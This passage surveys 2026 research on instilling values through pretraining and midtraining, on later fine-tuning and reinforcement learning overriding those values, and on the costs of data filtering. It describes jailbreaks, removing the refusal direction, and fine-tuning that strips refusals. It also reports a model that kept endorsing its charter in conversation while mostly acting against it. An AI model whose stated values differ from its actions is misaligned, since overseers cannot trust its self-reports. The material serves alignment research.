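In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. Each comment evaluated the preceding text against a written set of values. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data. One group of models was trained on them throughout pretraining and another only near the end. All the models then went through the same SFT, with answers written in the voice of the character from the comments.

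The timing of the comments affected the models' values but not their refusals. Models with 3 billion parameters made risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 19 percentage points less often when they saw the comments from the start than when they saw them only near the end. For models with 1.7 billion parameters and less training, the difference was only about 4 points. Adding the comments near the end was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, and all the models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than a model that had learned nothing from the harmful documents.

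Minder and colleagues then tried to undo what the models had learned. Suppressing the internal direction associated with refusal left every model vulnerable to jailbreaks, and the models with comments lost the most resistance. The models' values also weakened, but those that had seen the comments from the start still made better choices than the rest. Further training on chemistry had a similar effect. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, while the models with early comments still did better on values. Mixing a small amount of the original safety data into the chemistry training brought the rate back to about 2%.

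This supports the prediction that what a model learns in pretraining lasts longer. But the researchers measured values by the probability a model gave to each option, because these small models often hedged or refused when asked to answer freely. The advantage in the dilemmas also largely disappeared when the SFT answers did not match the character from pretraining. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the values would survive reinforcement learning.

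### When later training overrides pretraining

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers add texts in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues found that these texts can affect what a model learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

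*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) later showed how easily this effect can disappear. The experiment is set in an invented world where an AI system assigns crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When following the charter later meant choosing a more expensive crew, the model did so 90% of the time.

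Next, they repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a model about its values may therefore reveal little about what it will do.

This seems to contradict Ji and colleagues' elasticity hypothesis, which predicts that the larger dataset should have more influence. But 190 million tokens is small compared with all of pretraining, and ordinary text contains many examples of people looking for the lowest price. The few conflicting examples may have restored a preference the model already had. The reverse experiment fits this explanation. When midtraining favoured low prices, conflicting examples reduced the model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to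 46%, a smaller change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, reading about the charter made a difference of 34 percentage points after SFT but only 8 after GRPO without reasoning. When the model reasoned, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. The training examples never required the model to choose between the two motives, so GRPO gave it no incentive to favour the charter. Most of these results come from a single training run in one invented world.

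Research at AI companies has produced mixed results too. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* as finding that the effects tend to fade when models learn to reason. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training on documents about Claude's intended values improved its behaviour in new situations, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. The methods and training data differ too much to say which result is more typical.

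Jagadeesh and colleagues also produced broad effects without changing pretraining, by rewarding good traits during reinforcement learning. They report that the improvements held up under adversarial pressure. If reinforcement learning can do this, bad tendencies don't always have to be corrected before it begins.

### What filtering costs, and who benefits

The same facts about viruses can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. Filtering barely changed general test scores in *Deep Ignorance*, but those scores might not show that a model had become less useful to a virologist. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much so that they would miss fewer dangerous documents. A version that set a much higher bar for removing a document discarded only 0.9% of the main pretraining documents, compared with 8.4% under the strong filter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding texts lowered average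 scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Mistakes in pretraining are also expensive to correct. If a model refuses too broadly, a developer can train it a little more. If a filter removed useful knowledge, the developer has to teach the model that knowledge afterwards, and if the filter missed something dangerous, the surest fix is to start over. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000 in total, even though its models were far smaller than the leading ones.

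Filtering is most valuable for models that anyone can download. Their developers cannot monitor requests, block answers or recall copies, and users can train away refusals, so what the weights contain matters greatly. A company that serves a model from its own computers can also screen requests and answers, close accounts and decide who may fine-tune the model.

Such a company could even benefit from the main weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model look up sensitive papers in a database for trusted users, while other users get only the model. Anthropic described another approach in July 2026, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It confines sensitive knowledge to separate parts of the model that the developer can switch on or off. A switch would offer little protection if a downloadable model included the sensitive parts, so the developer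 would have to leave them out of the release.
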